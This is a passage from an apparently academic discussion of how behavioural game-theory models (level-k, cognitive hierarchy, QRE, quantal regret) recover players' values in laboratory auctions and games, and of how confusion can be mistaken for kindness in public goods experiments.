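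Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin developed a rival explanation, cursed equilibrium. In its extreme form, bidders correctly predict the distribution of the others' bids but ignore the connection between those bids and what the others know. In this auction they too bid their full estimates, so the analyst can recover the estimates without deciding which explanation is right.

Crawford and Iriberri fitted a mixture of types to four sets of laboratory auctions, using only inexperienced bidders' first five rounds. In three of the four sets, 59% to 65% of bidders were level-1 bidders who expected others to bid at random. Level-k reasoning fitted better than cursed equilibrium in two of the three common-value experiments, and better than a version of QRE without risk aversion in the one private-value experiment. The private-value comparison is weak evidence, because the distribution of values was so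 close to uniform that the main level-1 type's bids differed from equilibrium at only one value in one of the two treatments.

In the remaining experiment the share of this type was only 21%, and many people bid above their estimates. A level-2 type, which expects the others to bid too cautiously, fit these people best. Crawford and Iriberri suspect that they did not hold this belief, but knew that the winner would not pay her own bid and failed to see that a high bid could still cost them money. The model did not allow for this mistake, so the estimates would have misclassified it as a belief about the other bidders.

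In an experiment by Gary Charness and Dan Levin, people faced the same problem alone, with a computer in place of the other players, and still fell for the winner's curse. False beliefs about other people cannot explain that result. Some of the overbidding probably comes from a more general difficulty in reasoning about what an event like winning implies.

### Whether people have stable levels

In *Going... going... wrong*, Rasooly (2021) looked for simple auctions in which equilibrium and level-k predictions are far apart. One is an auction in which everyone pays their bid, whether or not they win. Suppose there are two bidders, and values and level-0 bids are both drawn evenly from the whole numbers 0 to 15. Raising her bid by 1 increases a level-1 bidder's chance of winning by 1/16. This is worth less than 1 to her even if her value is 15, so she bids 0. A level-2 bidder then bids 1 for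 any value of at least 2, and a level-3 bidder bids 2 for any value of at least 3. In equilibrium, bids rise to about half of the highest value.

If people used level-k reasoning, we could infer very little about their values from their bids, because a level-2 bidder would make the same bid at a value of 2 as at 15. But people bid far more than levels 1 to 3 allow, and equilibrium predicted their bids better. When Rasooly let the levels take any value, the estimates were typically between 30 and 35, which would mean that people think more than thirty steps ahead. These levels were almost unrelated to the same people's levels in another game that is known to encourage level-k reasoning. When asked to explain their bids, hardly anyone described reasoning in steps. The model also failed with other level-0 rules.

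This is a serious problem for inferring values. If levels were stable, an analyst could measure Ann's level in a game with known payoffs and use it to infer x in this one. The analyst can't identify Ann's level from the share of each type in a population, so defenders of level-k can't solve the problem by pointing out that these shares were similar in three of Crawford and Iriberri's experiments.

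Another approach is to ask people for their beliefs. Gill and Rosokha did this with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026). In each round, a player who defected while her partner cooperated earned 50, and her partner earned 12. If both defected, each earned 25, and if both cooperated, each earned 32, 40 or 48, depending on the version. After every round there was a 75% chance of another. The 394 students played 25 such games, and at the start of each they chose one of ten strategies, such as always defecting or copying the partner's last move. In the first and last games they also stated how likely they thought others were to choose each strategy, and earned more for accurate answers.

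The level-0 rule was to choose evenly among the ten strategies. A student counted as level 1 if her stated beliefs were close to this even spread and her strategy was close to the best reply to those beliefs. She counted as level 2 if her beliefs were close to some mixture of strategies that do well against an even spread and her strategy was close to the best reply to her beliefs. "Close" meant within 11% or 12% of the best achievable payoff. Gill and Rosokha chose this tolerance to maximise the number of students who fitted exactly one level.

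| Share of students who fitted | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| Only level 1 | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Only level 2 | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Both | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Neither | 30.7% | 34.1% |

Choices alone would not have distinguished these groups. In the version where cooperation paid least, a level-1 player would always defect. One student chose this strategy and was certain that others would too, which made her level 2. Another chose it but expected half of the others to defect and half to punish each defection twice, which fitted neither level.

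Some evidence suggests that the classification measures something real. Among students who fitted exactly one level, those who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of abstract reasoning were 9 percentage points more likely to be at level 2. The results also held when Gill and Rosokha changed the tolerance. Still, about a third of the students fitted neither level, and many others fitted both.

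Knowing players' beliefs does less to answer the objection that analysts can choose the level-0 rule to fit the data. Gill and Rosokha used the standard uniform rule, under which a level-0 player is equally likely to choose any of the listed strategies, but the behaviour this produces depends on which strategies are listed. Six of their ten strategies begin by cooperating, three begin by defecting and one chooses at random, so their level-0 player cooperates 65% of the time in the first round, compared with 50% for one who chose at random in each round.

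Their method also assumes that the students cared only about their money payoffs. A student who liked cooperating for its own sake might choose a strategy that earned her less, and so fit neither level. For an analyst who doesn't know the payoffs, the stated beliefs are more useful than the levels. If Ann accurately reports her belief b, the analyst can put it straight into the equation for x without knowing her level.

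### How cognitive hierarchy relates to QRE

The QRE calculations for Ann assumed one known precision. *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2008) lets precision vary from person to person, so the analyst must specify what each player believes about the others' precision. If everyone knows the true distribution, the model is a straightforward extension of QRE, and if everyone also has the same precision, it is ordinary QRE.

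In another version, truncated QRE, players cannot imagine anyone much more precise than themselves. Suppose the possible precisions are 0, γ, 2γ, 3γ and so on, and a player with precision kγ considers only people with lower precision and knows their relative numbers. Someone with precision 0 chooses at random. Someone with precision γ responds noisily to random play, and someone with precision 2γ responds less noisily to a mixture of those two types. As γ grows, everyone above the bottom approaches best-responding, as in the cognitive hierarchy model. Rogers and colleagues proved that the predicted frequencies converge to that model's in almost every finite game.

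The connection affects the inferred values because it ties b to λ. In ordinary QRE, the analyst can vary Ann's precision and leave her belief at 0.60, but in truncated QRE, people with low precision also have the least accurate beliefs. If Ann is one step above the bottom, she always expects L half the time, so x rises from 4.31 to 6 as γ goes from 1 to infinity, compared with a rise from 3.25 to 4.67 under QRE.

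Neither quantal response equilibrium (QRE) nor the cognitive hierarchy model was better in all 17 games that Rogers and colleagues tested. In one game, 63% of players chose an equilibrium action that step-by-step reasoning from random play would never reach. QRE predicted 64%, while the cognitive hierarchy model's best fit was random choice.

The cognitive hierarchy predicted row players' choices better than QRE in a version of matching pennies where each player had two identical copies of one action. The row player earned 50 if she chose Up and the column player chose Left, and between 10 and 20 otherwise. Row players chose Up 78% of the time. The cognitive hierarchy predicted 73%, and QRE, which gives too much weight to copies, predicted 51%. Column players chose Left 71% of the time, so an analyst who assumed Nash equilibrium and did not know the payoff of 50 would infer that it was about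 14. A level-1 row player, who expects each of the three columns equally often, would choose Up only if that payoff were at least 30.

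## Which assumption recovers known values in experiments

We know the true payoff in that last game was 50, so we can tell that an estimate of 14 is badly wrong. This comparison is impossible with field data, because nobody knows a bidder's or an advertiser's true value. In a laboratory, the experimenter assigns the values and pays people accordingly, so someone with a value of $20 who wins at a price of $15 leaves with $5. Researchers can then estimate the values from the recorded choices alone and compare the estimates with the truth.

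The test assumes that participants want only the assigned money. If someone also enjoys winning, a method that correctly detects this will appear to overestimate her value.

### First-price auctions

Bajari and Hortacsu used bids from an experiment that Dyer, Kagel and Levin published in 1989. Eighteen MBA students, in three groups of six, took part in 28 auctions each, with values spread evenly between $0 and $30. Each student submitted two bids, one for competing in a group of three and one for a group of six, before a coin toss decided the group size. After every auction the experimenters wrote all the bids and values on a blackboard, so the students learned far more about their rivals than most real bidders do.

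In equilibrium, students should have bid 67% of their value with three bidders and 83% with six. They actually bid about 81% and 87%. The Nash formula multiplies bids by 1.5 with three bidders and by 1.2 with six, so it should overestimate values by about 22% and 4%, respectively. Consistent with this, the three-bidder estimates put a noticeable share of values between $30 and $40, although no student had a value above $30. With six bidders, the estimated distribution of values did not differ significantly from the true one.

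Bajari and Hortacsu also compared average bid shading, the percentage by which people bid below their value. For three bidders, they report a true figure of 30% and an estimate of 18%. These figures appear to be swapped, because students who bid 81% of their value shade by about 19%, and overestimating their values means overestimating their shading too.

They then tried three other models and a second version of the Nash model. The table shows the average gap between the estimated and true cumulative distributions of values. A gap of 0.10 means the estimated share of values below a given amount was wrong by 10 percentage points on average.

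| Model | Three bidders | Six bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, identical risk-neutral bidders | 0.107 | 0.039 |
| Nash, risk-neutral bidders who differ | 0.031 | 0.053 |
| Nash, risk-averse bidders | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 0.118 | 0.105 |
| Learning from past bids | 0.132 | 0.050 |

The version with differing bidders gives each rival j her own bid distribution Gⱼ, with density gⱼ, and infers a value of

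**v = b + 1 / Σⱼ [gⱼ(b)/Gⱼ(b)],**

where the sum runs over the bidder's rivals. Bajari and Hortacsu preferred this version, because it greatly reduced the error with three bidders and needed no outside information about risk aversion. They admit that they have no deep explanation of why it works.

Allowing bidders to differ may have corrected much less of the error than the table suggests, because the values reported for three-bidder auctions look too low. If a rival's values are spread evenly from zero and the rival always bids the same share of value, Gⱼ(b)/gⱼ(b) equals b whatever that share is. With two such rivals, the formula still gives at least 1.5 times the bid. Yet the reported values average only about 1.25 times the bids with three bidders, almost the same multiple as with six. This would be explained if the calculation had summed over all five other students in the group, when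 only two were rivals in the auction.

The risk-averse model has the smallest average gap, but only because Bajari and Hortacsu fixed its main parameter, θ, at one half. The formula then multiplies three-bidder bids by 1.25, so a bid of 81% of the value gives an estimate of 101%. When they tried to estimate risk aversion from the bids, the results for two of the three groups were impossibly high, so they took one half from other experiments. Even using the true values, they found that most students looked less risk-averse when bidding against five rivals than against two. Risk aversion is therefore a useful correction here, but it probably doesn't fully explain the overbidding.

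The learning model assumes that bidders estimate their rivals' behaviour from the bids on the blackboard and best-respond to that estimate. The values inferred under this assumption were too low with three bidders and too high with six. The bids a student had seen varied from group to group. Under the model, this variation should have strongly affected her own bids, but it didn't.

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) had trouble recovering the values for a different reason. Bajari and Hortacsu assumed that values were spread evenly between two unknown limits, and estimated these limits and the precision λ. The true limits were 0 and 30, but the estimates were 2.31 and 38.12 with three bidders, and 8.44 and 31.21 with six. A bid below $10 has almost no chance of beating five rivals, so all such bids are worth about the same, and the logit rule predicts that someone with a very low value will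 choose among them almost at random. The students instead bid close to their value when they had little hope of winning, and nobody bid above it.

### Advertising auctions

The students in that experiment had a fairly simple task. Nisan and Noti (2017), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, studied a harder one, in which 120 people played advertisers competing for places on a web page. Each group of five took part in 1,500 auctions, one every second for 25 minutes, and could change their bids whenever they liked. Each person in a group had a different value per click (21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins). Half of the groups had to work out their values from what they earned.

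The experiment used two payment rules. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, bidding one's true value is the best choice whatever the others do, so an analyst who assumes equilibrium can take a person's average bid as her value. Under the generalised second-price (GSP) rule, which search engines commonly used, the best bid depends on the other bids and there are many equilibria. Nisan and Noti tried two established ways of inferring values from GSP bids. One assumes a particular equilibrium, but only 13.3% of the auctions had bids that fit that equilibrium, under any set of values, without adjustment.

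Bidding never settled down, and people changed their bids more often as the session went on, even under the VCG rule. They reduced their regret, but unequally. In the second half of the session, people with the highest value earned within 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned them, while people with the lowest value missed out on more than half. Those with the lowest value tended to overbid, apparently because rational bidding would have left them in the worst places on the page.

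All the methods therefore tended to overestimate the lowest values. Under GSP, choosing the value with the least regret overestimated the lowest value by 37% on average. The experimenters assigned values at random, so the people with low values were no more competitive by nature than the others. Their position in the game made them bid as if clicks were worth more to them than they were.

In their companion paper, Nisan and Noti applied quantal regret, which averages over possible values and gives less weight to those with more regret. The next table uses root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error, which emphasises large errors. The last row is a benchmark that shows the error from ignoring the bids and always guessing 30.5, the middle of the range from 1 to 60 that Nisan and Noti allowed.

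| Method | Error under VCG (coins) | Error under GSP (coins) |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 6.46 | 9.73 and 9.87 |
| Value with the least regret | 6.26 | 8.02 |
| Quantal regret | 4.22 | 5.09 |
| Always guessing 30.5 | 8.85 | 8.85 |

Under GSP, both equilibrium methods did worse than the constant guess. Quantal regret did much better, and its advantage held for a wide range of λ and when Nisan and Noti dropped the first half of each session. But averaging also pulls every estimate towards the middle of the permitted range, which in this experiment was close to the average true value of 33. This helps to correct overestimates of low values and underestimates of high ones, but it would help less if all the true values lay near one end of the range.

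### Repeated two-by-two games

Nisan and Noti's other test used an experiment by Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura with 12 two-by-two games like Ann and Ben's. In each of the 108 sessions, four row players and four column players played one game 200 times against changing opponents. They knew all the payoffs and saw the other player's choice after every round. Nisan and Noti hid one of the eight payoffs, estimated it from the average frequency of each choice in the session, and repeated this for each of the other seven.

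Noti (2021), in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, used the same data to compare six methods. Three of them rely on equilibrium concepts that allow for limited information or emotional reactions:

- **Action-sampling equilibrium:** a player remembers a sample of her opponents' past choices and best-responds to it.
- **Payoff-sampling equilibrium:** a player remembers a sample of payoffs from each of her own actions and chooses the action with the highest total.
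- **Impulse-balance equilibrium:** after each round, a player feels drawn to her other action if it would have paid more. Losses count double, relative to the payoff she could have guaranteed herself. In equilibrium, the pulls in the two directions are equal on average.

Suppose Ann remembers 12 of Ben's choices. He plays L 60% of the time, but its share in her sample may be higher or lower. If x is slightly below 4, U is her better action only when she remembers at least nine plays of L, which happens 23% of the time. If x is slightly above 4, eight are enough, and she plays U 44% of the time. At exactly 4, she is indifferent when she remembers eight, and if she then chooses at random, she plays U 33% of the time. This is the closest the model can get to her actual 30%, so the estimate of x is 4. Payoff sampling with six payoffs per action gives about 3.8. Both estimates are below the Nash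 estimate of 4.67 because, as in QRE, they also depend on how often Ann herself plays each action.

Noti's results vary considerably with the choice of error measure. One measure, the hit rate, is the percentage of estimates within 3 of the true payoff, in games with payoffs from 0 to 22.

| Method | Root mean squared error | Average error | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal regret | 2.32 | 2.09 | 81.1% |
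| Action sampling | 2.39 | 2.04 | 85.4% |
| Payoff sampling | 2.59 | 2.18 | 85.0% |
| Impulse balance | 2.81 | 2.44 | 82.1% |
| QRE | 2.82 | 2.25 | 82.5% |
| Nash equilibrium | 3.41 | 2.99 | 68.9% |

Nash equilibrium did worst on every measure, and the other five methods had significantly smaller errors. The ranking of those five is much less certain. Quantal regret had the lowest root mean squared error because it rarely made large errors, while the behavioural equilibria were close to the known values more often but sometimes far off. Among the five, quantal regret's advantage was statistically significant only over impulse balance.

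The methods also relied on information that a field analyst would lack. Noti set λ for QRE at 1.05 and the sample sizes at 12 and 6 because these values best fitted the same experiment when the payoffs were known. Quantal regret used a rule of thumb for its λ, but all six methods limited their payoff estimates to between 0 and 22, the lowest and highest payoffs in the 12 games. Widening this range to 40 increased every method's error and made impulse balance worse than Nash equilibrium.

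The ranking can also change when the analyst knows more about the game. In six of the games, the players' payoffs always added to the same total. When Nisan and Noti used this fact to combine the evidence from both players, choosing the payoff with the least regret gave an error of 1.66, compared with 1.94 for quantal regret and 2.35 for Nash equilibrium. Inferring payoffs from one person's play at a time raised the errors across all 12 games to 2.95 for quantal regret and 4.72 for Nash equilibrium.

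### Games played only once

People in those experiments had time to learn. Chui and colleagues instead asked online participants to play 24 different games once each, with no chance to practise. Every game was symmetric with three actions per player, and each person played against the choices of the previous participant.

To create a value to estimate, Chui and colleagues split each payoff into units of an imaginary good and an amount of money. If the good is worth 10 a unit, a payoff of 60 could be four units plus 20 in money, or eight units minus 20. Participants saw only the 60, while the analyst sees the units and the money and has to work out from participants' choices that a unit is worth 10. Researchers can therefore use the same choices to test any value, without the risk that participants get the arithmetic wrong. Chui and colleagues tested five values, with 25 random splits for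 each. The table shows the average error for three of them, as a percentage of the true value.

| Model | True value 5 | True value 20 | True value 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1,041% | 64% | 20% |
| QRE | 14% | 11% | 10% |
| QRE with random level-0 players | 827% | 37% | 10% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, random level 0 | 193% | 12% | 8% |
| QRE with payoff-sensitive level-0 players | 8% | 6% | 7% |
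| Cognitive hierarchy, payoff-sensitive level 0 | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| Payoff-sensitive level-0 players only | 13% | 12% | 12% |

The payoff-sensitive rule is the quantal-linear4 rule from the previous section. Both models that combine it with strategic players recovered the value to within 8% on average. When Chui and colleagues added it to Nash equilibrium, the share of estimates within 10% of the true value rose from 12% to 69%.

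The very large errors at low values are harder to interpret. The random splits contain proportionally more units when each unit is worth less, so the total worth of the good in each payoff covers the same range whether a unit is worth 5 or 80. An estimate twice the true value would therefore distort the payoffs in the same way in both cases. If the computer always found the value that best fitted the choices, the average percentage error should be about the same at every true value.

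The difference probably comes from the numerical search for the best-fitting value. Chui and colleagues found this problem with an earlier version of their level-0 rule, where the search often stopped at a value that fitted artificial data worse than the true one did. Random level-0 players make such failures more likely because their choices do not depend on the value. If the model attributes nearly all behaviour to them, almost any value fits equally well. Plain QRE cannot do this because it has no level-0 players. QRE with random level-0 players did far worse than plain QRE at a true value of 5, but equally well at 40 and 80, so the result is more evidence of the difficulty of estimating the model than of how people think. The results at 80 are a fairer comparison, and Nash equilibrium still had twice the error of QRE there and four times that of the best model.

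Chui (2023), in *Estimating the Preferences of Imperfectly Rational Agents*, repeated the test on 86 games from other researchers and found similar errors. In one additional set of participants, though, no model was significantly better than any other. Chui suggests that some games simply carry less information about values. If two actions give xᵢ and xⱼ units of the good on average, and xᵢ is the larger, the error in the inferred value is at most about

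2ε / [λ(xᵢ − xⱼ)],

where ε is the proportional error in the observed frequencies. When two actions give nearly the same amount of the good, people's choice between them reveals little about what the good is worth, and even small sampling errors matter. This bound assumes that the logit rule and λ are correct, so it doesn't cover errors from choosing the wrong model.

### Why Nash equilibrium does better in some tests than in others

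Assuming Nash equilibrium recovered the distribution of values well in first-price auctions with six bidders, but it was the worst method in the two-by-two games and in the games people played once. Lack of experience can explain part of the poor result in the games played once, because those participants had no feedback and it was not very plausible that they had correct beliefs about how others would play.

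The remaining differences in the results depend more on how the Nash calculation uses the data than on experience. The players in the two-by-two games had 200 rounds with full feedback and the advertisers had 1,500 auctions, many more than the bidders in the first-price auctions. In a first-price auction, the Nash calculation starts from the person's own bid and adds an amount for shading. With six bidders, that amount is only a fifth of the bid, so even a large percentage error in it has a limited effect on the inferred value. With three bidders, it is half the bid, and the Nash assumption did much worse.

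In a two-by-two game, by contrast, the estimate depends entirely on the opponent's frequencies, so any departure from equilibrium directly distorts the inferred payoff. The earlier example with a Nash estimate of 13.7 and a true payoff of 10 comes from Selten and Chmura's experiment. In equilibrium the column players would have chosen Left 91% of the time, but they chose it only 68%.

The tests also measured different things. Bajari and Hortacsu compared whole distributions of values, so an overestimate for one bidder can partly cancel an underestimate for another. Noti measured the error in each individual payoff, so errors can't cancel in this way. Rasooly points out that first-price auctions with evenly spread values provide little evidence on whether equilibrium or level-k reasoning describes bidders better, so recovering values accurately in those auctions is not specific evidence for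 equilibrium.

### Predicting behaviour and recovering values

In these experiments, how well a model predicted behaviour was not a reliable guide to how well it recovered values. Selten and Chmura found that the four behavioural equilibria, including QRE, predicted play in their games about equally well. Noti found that the same models differed in how accurately they recovered payoffs, and that both sampling methods were significantly more accurate than impulse balance.

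Goeree, Holt and Palfrey successfully fitted QRE with risk aversion to bids in first-price auctions, but they knew the bidders' values and had to estimate only precision and risk aversion. When Bajari and Hortacsu tried to estimate the values as well, the fit was extremely poor. A model that predicts realistic bids from known values can still fail to recover values from bids if many combinations of values, precision and risk aversion produce similar bids.

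A small error in predicted behaviour can produce a large error in an inferred value. Suppose λ is 1 and a model predicts that Ann will play U 33% of the time instead of 30%. If Ben plays L 60% of the time, this changes the inferred x by about 0.23. If he plays L only 10% of the time, the same prediction error changes it by about 1.4, because x affects Ann's payoff only when Ben plays L. Someone who compares models only by how well they predict Ann's choices would count these two errors as equal.

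A model can also recover values reasonably well but predict behaviour poorly. Chui and colleagues estimated each model on half of their games and used it to predict participants' average payoffs in the other half. When the true value was 5, the model with only payoff-sensitive level-0 players recovered that value about as accurately as QRE did, but its error in predicting average payoffs was 56%, compared with 24% for QRE.

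Economists often estimate values to predict what will happen after the rules change, and some experiments test such predictions directly. In *Estimating dynamic games of oligopolistic competition*, Salz and Vespa (2020) had participants play firms that repeatedly decided whether to enter or leave a market. They estimated the payoffs by assuming a Markov-perfect equilibrium, in which firms respond only to current conditions and not to their rivals' past behaviour. They then predicted play under new conditions and ran those conditions in the laboratory. They found that collusion caused only modest errors, although colluding firms violate the assumption by rewarding and punishing past behaviour, while inertia could cause large errors. If firms stay in a market mainly out of habit, an analyst who assumes equilibrium may conclude that leaving is costly or staying is profitable, and that mistake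 will affect every prediction.

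## How strategic behaviour is mistaken for kindness, fairness or honesty

A firm that stays in a market out of habit can look as if it values being there. In the same way, people can seem to value kindness, fairness or honesty when they are really responding to expectations, incentives or confusion. Crediting their values with the effects of these other causes is misattribution. It has four common forms, and experimenters can test for each by changing or removing the suspected cause:

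| Real cause | Mistaken for | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A belief, perhaps wrong, that others will cooperate | A taste for cooperating | Change the belief, or ask for a choice at each possible action by the others |
| Mistakes | Generosity | Remove everyone who could benefit, or change which choice is best for a selfish player |
| Fear of how others will react | Concern for them | Take away their power to react |
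| Hope of a later reward | Goodwill | Have people meet only once, or with a partner who cannot respond |

### Beliefs that look like altruism

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players cooperates or defects. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each earns 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 7 and the other earns 0.

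Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, models altruism as a weight α on the other player's money, so a player values an outcome at her own earnings plus α times the other's. Let q be the probability she assigns to the other cooperating. If the other cooperates, her own cooperation costs her 1 and gives the other 6 more. If the other defects, it costs her 3 and gives the other 4 more. She therefore cooperates if

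**α ≥ [q + 3(1 − q)] / [6q + 4(1 − q)].**

A player who is sure that the other will cooperate needs an α of only 0.17 to cooperate herself, while one who is sure that the other will defect needs 0.75. If an analyst sees a player cooperate and assumes she gave the other a 50% chance of cooperating, he will infer an α of at least 0.4. If she actually put that chance at 90%, an α of 0.21 would have been enough.

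Even when people's beliefs about each other are correct, those beliefs can make people with the same values behave differently. Suppose everyone in two towns has an α of 0.3. People in one town expect each other to cooperate, so they do, while people in the other expect defection and defect. The first town will look kinder, even though α is the same in both. Hashidate proves that two such outcomes can also coexist when players do not know each other's α, provided that the fear of being exploited outweighs the temptation to exploit.

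### Why mistakes look generous in public goods games

A public goods game extends this dilemma to a group, and each player chooses how much to give. In *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (Andreoni, 1995), students played in groups of five and each had 60 tokens per round. A token they kept earned them 1 cent, and a token they gave to the group earned every member half a cent. Giving a token therefore cost the giver half a cent and earned the other four members a total of 2 cents.

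A selfish player should give nothing, and she can't give less, so any mistake she makes looks like generosity. A player who chose at random would give 30 tokens on average. An analyst who assumed that players make no mistakes would have to conclude that this player values the others' money at exactly a quarter of her own, since only then would she be willing to give some tokens and keep the rest.

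Andreoni changed how students earned money to estimate how much of their giving came from confusion. Forty students played the usual game. Another 40 received cash according to their rank within the group, from 95 cents for the highest earner to 65 cents for the lowest. Giving still lowered a student's rank, but it could no longer raise the group's total pay, so students had little reason to give out of kindness. A third set of 40 saw their ranks but earned money in the usual way, which showed the effect of knowing their rank by itself.

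Students gave something in 72% of choices in the usual game, 57% when they saw their rank but weren't paid by it, and 26% when they were paid by rank. Andreoni attributed the 26% to confusion and the difference between 57% and 26% to kindness. Averaged over the ten rounds, confusion accounted for 33% of the choices to give and kindness for 43%, while another 23% could have been either. The share due to confusion fell from 81% in the first round to 14% in the last.

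These shares count how often students gave anything. If we count tokens instead, only 23% of giving was clearly kindness, 28% was confusion, and almost half could have been either.

In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) had some students play with computers, so that their giving could not benefit another person. Twenty students played in groups of four people, and 32 each played with three computers. These 32 knew in advance how much the computers would give and that their own choices could not change it. They gave 28.6% of their tokens, compared with 52.8% among the students who played with people, so Houser and Kurzban attribute 54% of the giving in the human groups to confusion.

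Giving to computers fell from 46% of tokens in the first round to 14% in the last, while giving to people fell only from 62% to 51%. Houser and Kurzban conclude that declining confusion can explain the whole decline in giving. If giving to people minus giving to computers measures giving for social reasons, that giving more than doubled, from 16% of tokens to 37%. Some of it may not have been kindness, because the groups of people stayed together for all ten rounds and a selfish student could have given to keep the others giving. Andreoni had avoided this problem by forming new groups every round.

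Researchers can also change which choice is best for a selfish player. Cognition and Culture's *A deflationary approach to economic games* describes a study by Rolf Kümmerli and colleagues, who designed games in which people earned the most by giving everything. Players gave more than in the usual game, but not everything. Their reluctance to choose an extreme, which looks like generosity in the usual game, made them look uncooperative in these games.

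Studies of public goods games have found that people who decide quickly give more, which some researchers interpret as intuitive generosity. But Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund (2018) caution in *Error-Prone Inference from Response Time* that fast decisions are also more prone to error.

### Estimating altruism and error together

Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998), in *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games*, put both explanations into one model, in which players care about each other's money and also choose with logit noise. In Andreoni's game, giving g tokens changes a player's payoff by (2α − 0.5)g cents. The probability that she gives g tokens is therefore proportional to

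**exp( λ(2α − 0.5)g ).**

The player's choices in this game reveal only the product λ(2α − 0.5), where α measures her altruism and λ her precision. The product is −0.5λ for a selfish player (α = 0) and −0.1λ for an altruist with α = 0.2. These two players behave identically if the altruist's λ is five times as high, so no amount of data from this game alone can show whether a player is selfish and careless or fairly kind and careful.

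Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, solved this problem by varying the cost of giving separately from its benefit to others. Thirty-two students each made ten choices, with 25 tokens worth 5 cents each and no feedback. In four of these choices, the student had one partner, and giving a token cost her 1 cent. Only the benefit to the partner changed:

| Benefit to the partner per token | 2 cents | 4 cents | 6 cents | 12 cents |
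|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of tokens given | 6.7 | 12.4 | 11.7 | 14.5 |

If the students were selfish and gave only by mistake, the benefit to the partner should not have affected how much they gave. Under the logit rule, selfish players also cannot give more than half of their tokens on average, yet these students gave an average of 14.5 out of 25 tokens when the benefit was greatest. When the benefit was 6 cents, raising the cost from 1 cent to 3 cents reduced the average gift from 11.7 tokens to 7.7. Goeree and colleagues conclude that both altruism and noise are needed to explain the results.

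This is good evidence against purely random mistakes, but confusion can be systematic. A student who wrongly thought she would receive the benefit herself would also have given more as it rose. The students saw all ten versions together, which may have encouraged them to react to the differences. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, people made a single decision, and a higher return did not significantly increase giving, although the model of altruism and error predicts that it would.

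### Whether conditional cooperators are confused

In 2001, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked people how much they would give for each average amount the others might give. This procedure, called the strategy method, removes the need to guess what the others will do. About half of the participants were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Many researchers have replicated this result and interpreted it as a preference for fairness.

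In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016), Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West had people play a public-goods game with computer partners and found the same types of player, in similar proportions, as in games with human partners. Fairness could therefore explain almost none of the conditional cooperation. In an Oxford press release, *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions* (2016), Burton-Chellew said many conditional cooperators seemed to think generosity would earn them money.

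That study had only 72 participants. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, had 845 people complete the task with both people and computers as partners. They found that 76% cooperated conditionally with people and 69% did so with computers. Average gifts to computers were 89% as large as gifts to people. Only 7% of participants matched the gifts of people and gave computers nothing, as a rational person who cares about fairness should.

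One reply is that participants may have understood the game but ignored the fact that their partners were computers. *Conditional cooperation* (2016), a blog post by an experimental economist, points out that people often face public goods problems in everyday life, whereas cooperating with a computer is odd, so it would be strange if they misunderstood the familiar part of the instructions but fully absorbed the unfamiliar part. The post also argues that the near-identical behaviour supports this reading, because conditional cooperators in other experiments respond when incentives change.

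Better instructions do not settle whether people give in public goods games out of kindness or confusion. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, let people play only after they had answered a quiz correctly. By their measure, at most 4% then misunderstood the game. They conclude that social preferences drive giving to people, and that social norms may explain giving to computers. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, note that 74% of participants in Wang and Li's second experiment answered incorrectly when asked whether the amount a player should give to earn the most depends on what the others give. The correct answer is no, and Strømland and colleagues suggest that people who said yes may have thought they could influence the others within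 the round.

Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with fewer quiz questions, so they could not show that the quiz reduced confusion. In another experiment, reported in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, telling people which strategies maximise their own income and the group's had no significant effect on giving. This result is harder to reconcile with the view that people give because they do not know which strategy earns them the most.

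The most informative test so far comes from Katuščák and Miklánek (2025), in *De-biasing the Measurement of Conditional Cooperation*. They reduced confusion with groups of two, a full table of earnings and a quiz that they checked individually. Some participants chose a gift for each amount their partner might give. Others chose a gift for each value of a random number that had nothing to do with the partner. Katuščák and Miklánek also suspected that a form with a separate space for every number pressed people to vary their answers, so they let half of the participants choose a fixed or random gift instead. The table shows how many counted as conditional cooperators:

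| | Partner's gift | Meaningless random number |
|---|---|---|
| Had to answer for every number | 65.0% | 28.6% |
| Could choose a fixed or random gift instead | 39.7% | 4.6% |

Random answers would have produced about 5%. The two columns differ by 36 percentage points in the first row and 35 in the second, so both versions suggest that roughly a third of people really respond to what their partner gives. This is much more than 7%, but far less than the usual measure suggests. The test measures only whether people match their partner's gifts. Someone who gives the same amount whatever the partner does may also be kind, and in the random-number version, 53% of those who could choose a fixed or random gift gave something unconditionally.

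Wolff (2025) found that a Nash equilibrium built from people's stated conditional gifts predicts average giving in one-off games well. This shows that what people say they would give is not just noise, but a consistent misunderstanding would also make their behaviour predictable.

The dispute also extends to why giving declines over time. Andreoni suggested that kind people stop giving when others fail to reciprocate. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated information about what others gave from information about players' own earnings. Their results suggest that people give less mainly because they learn which choices earn them more.

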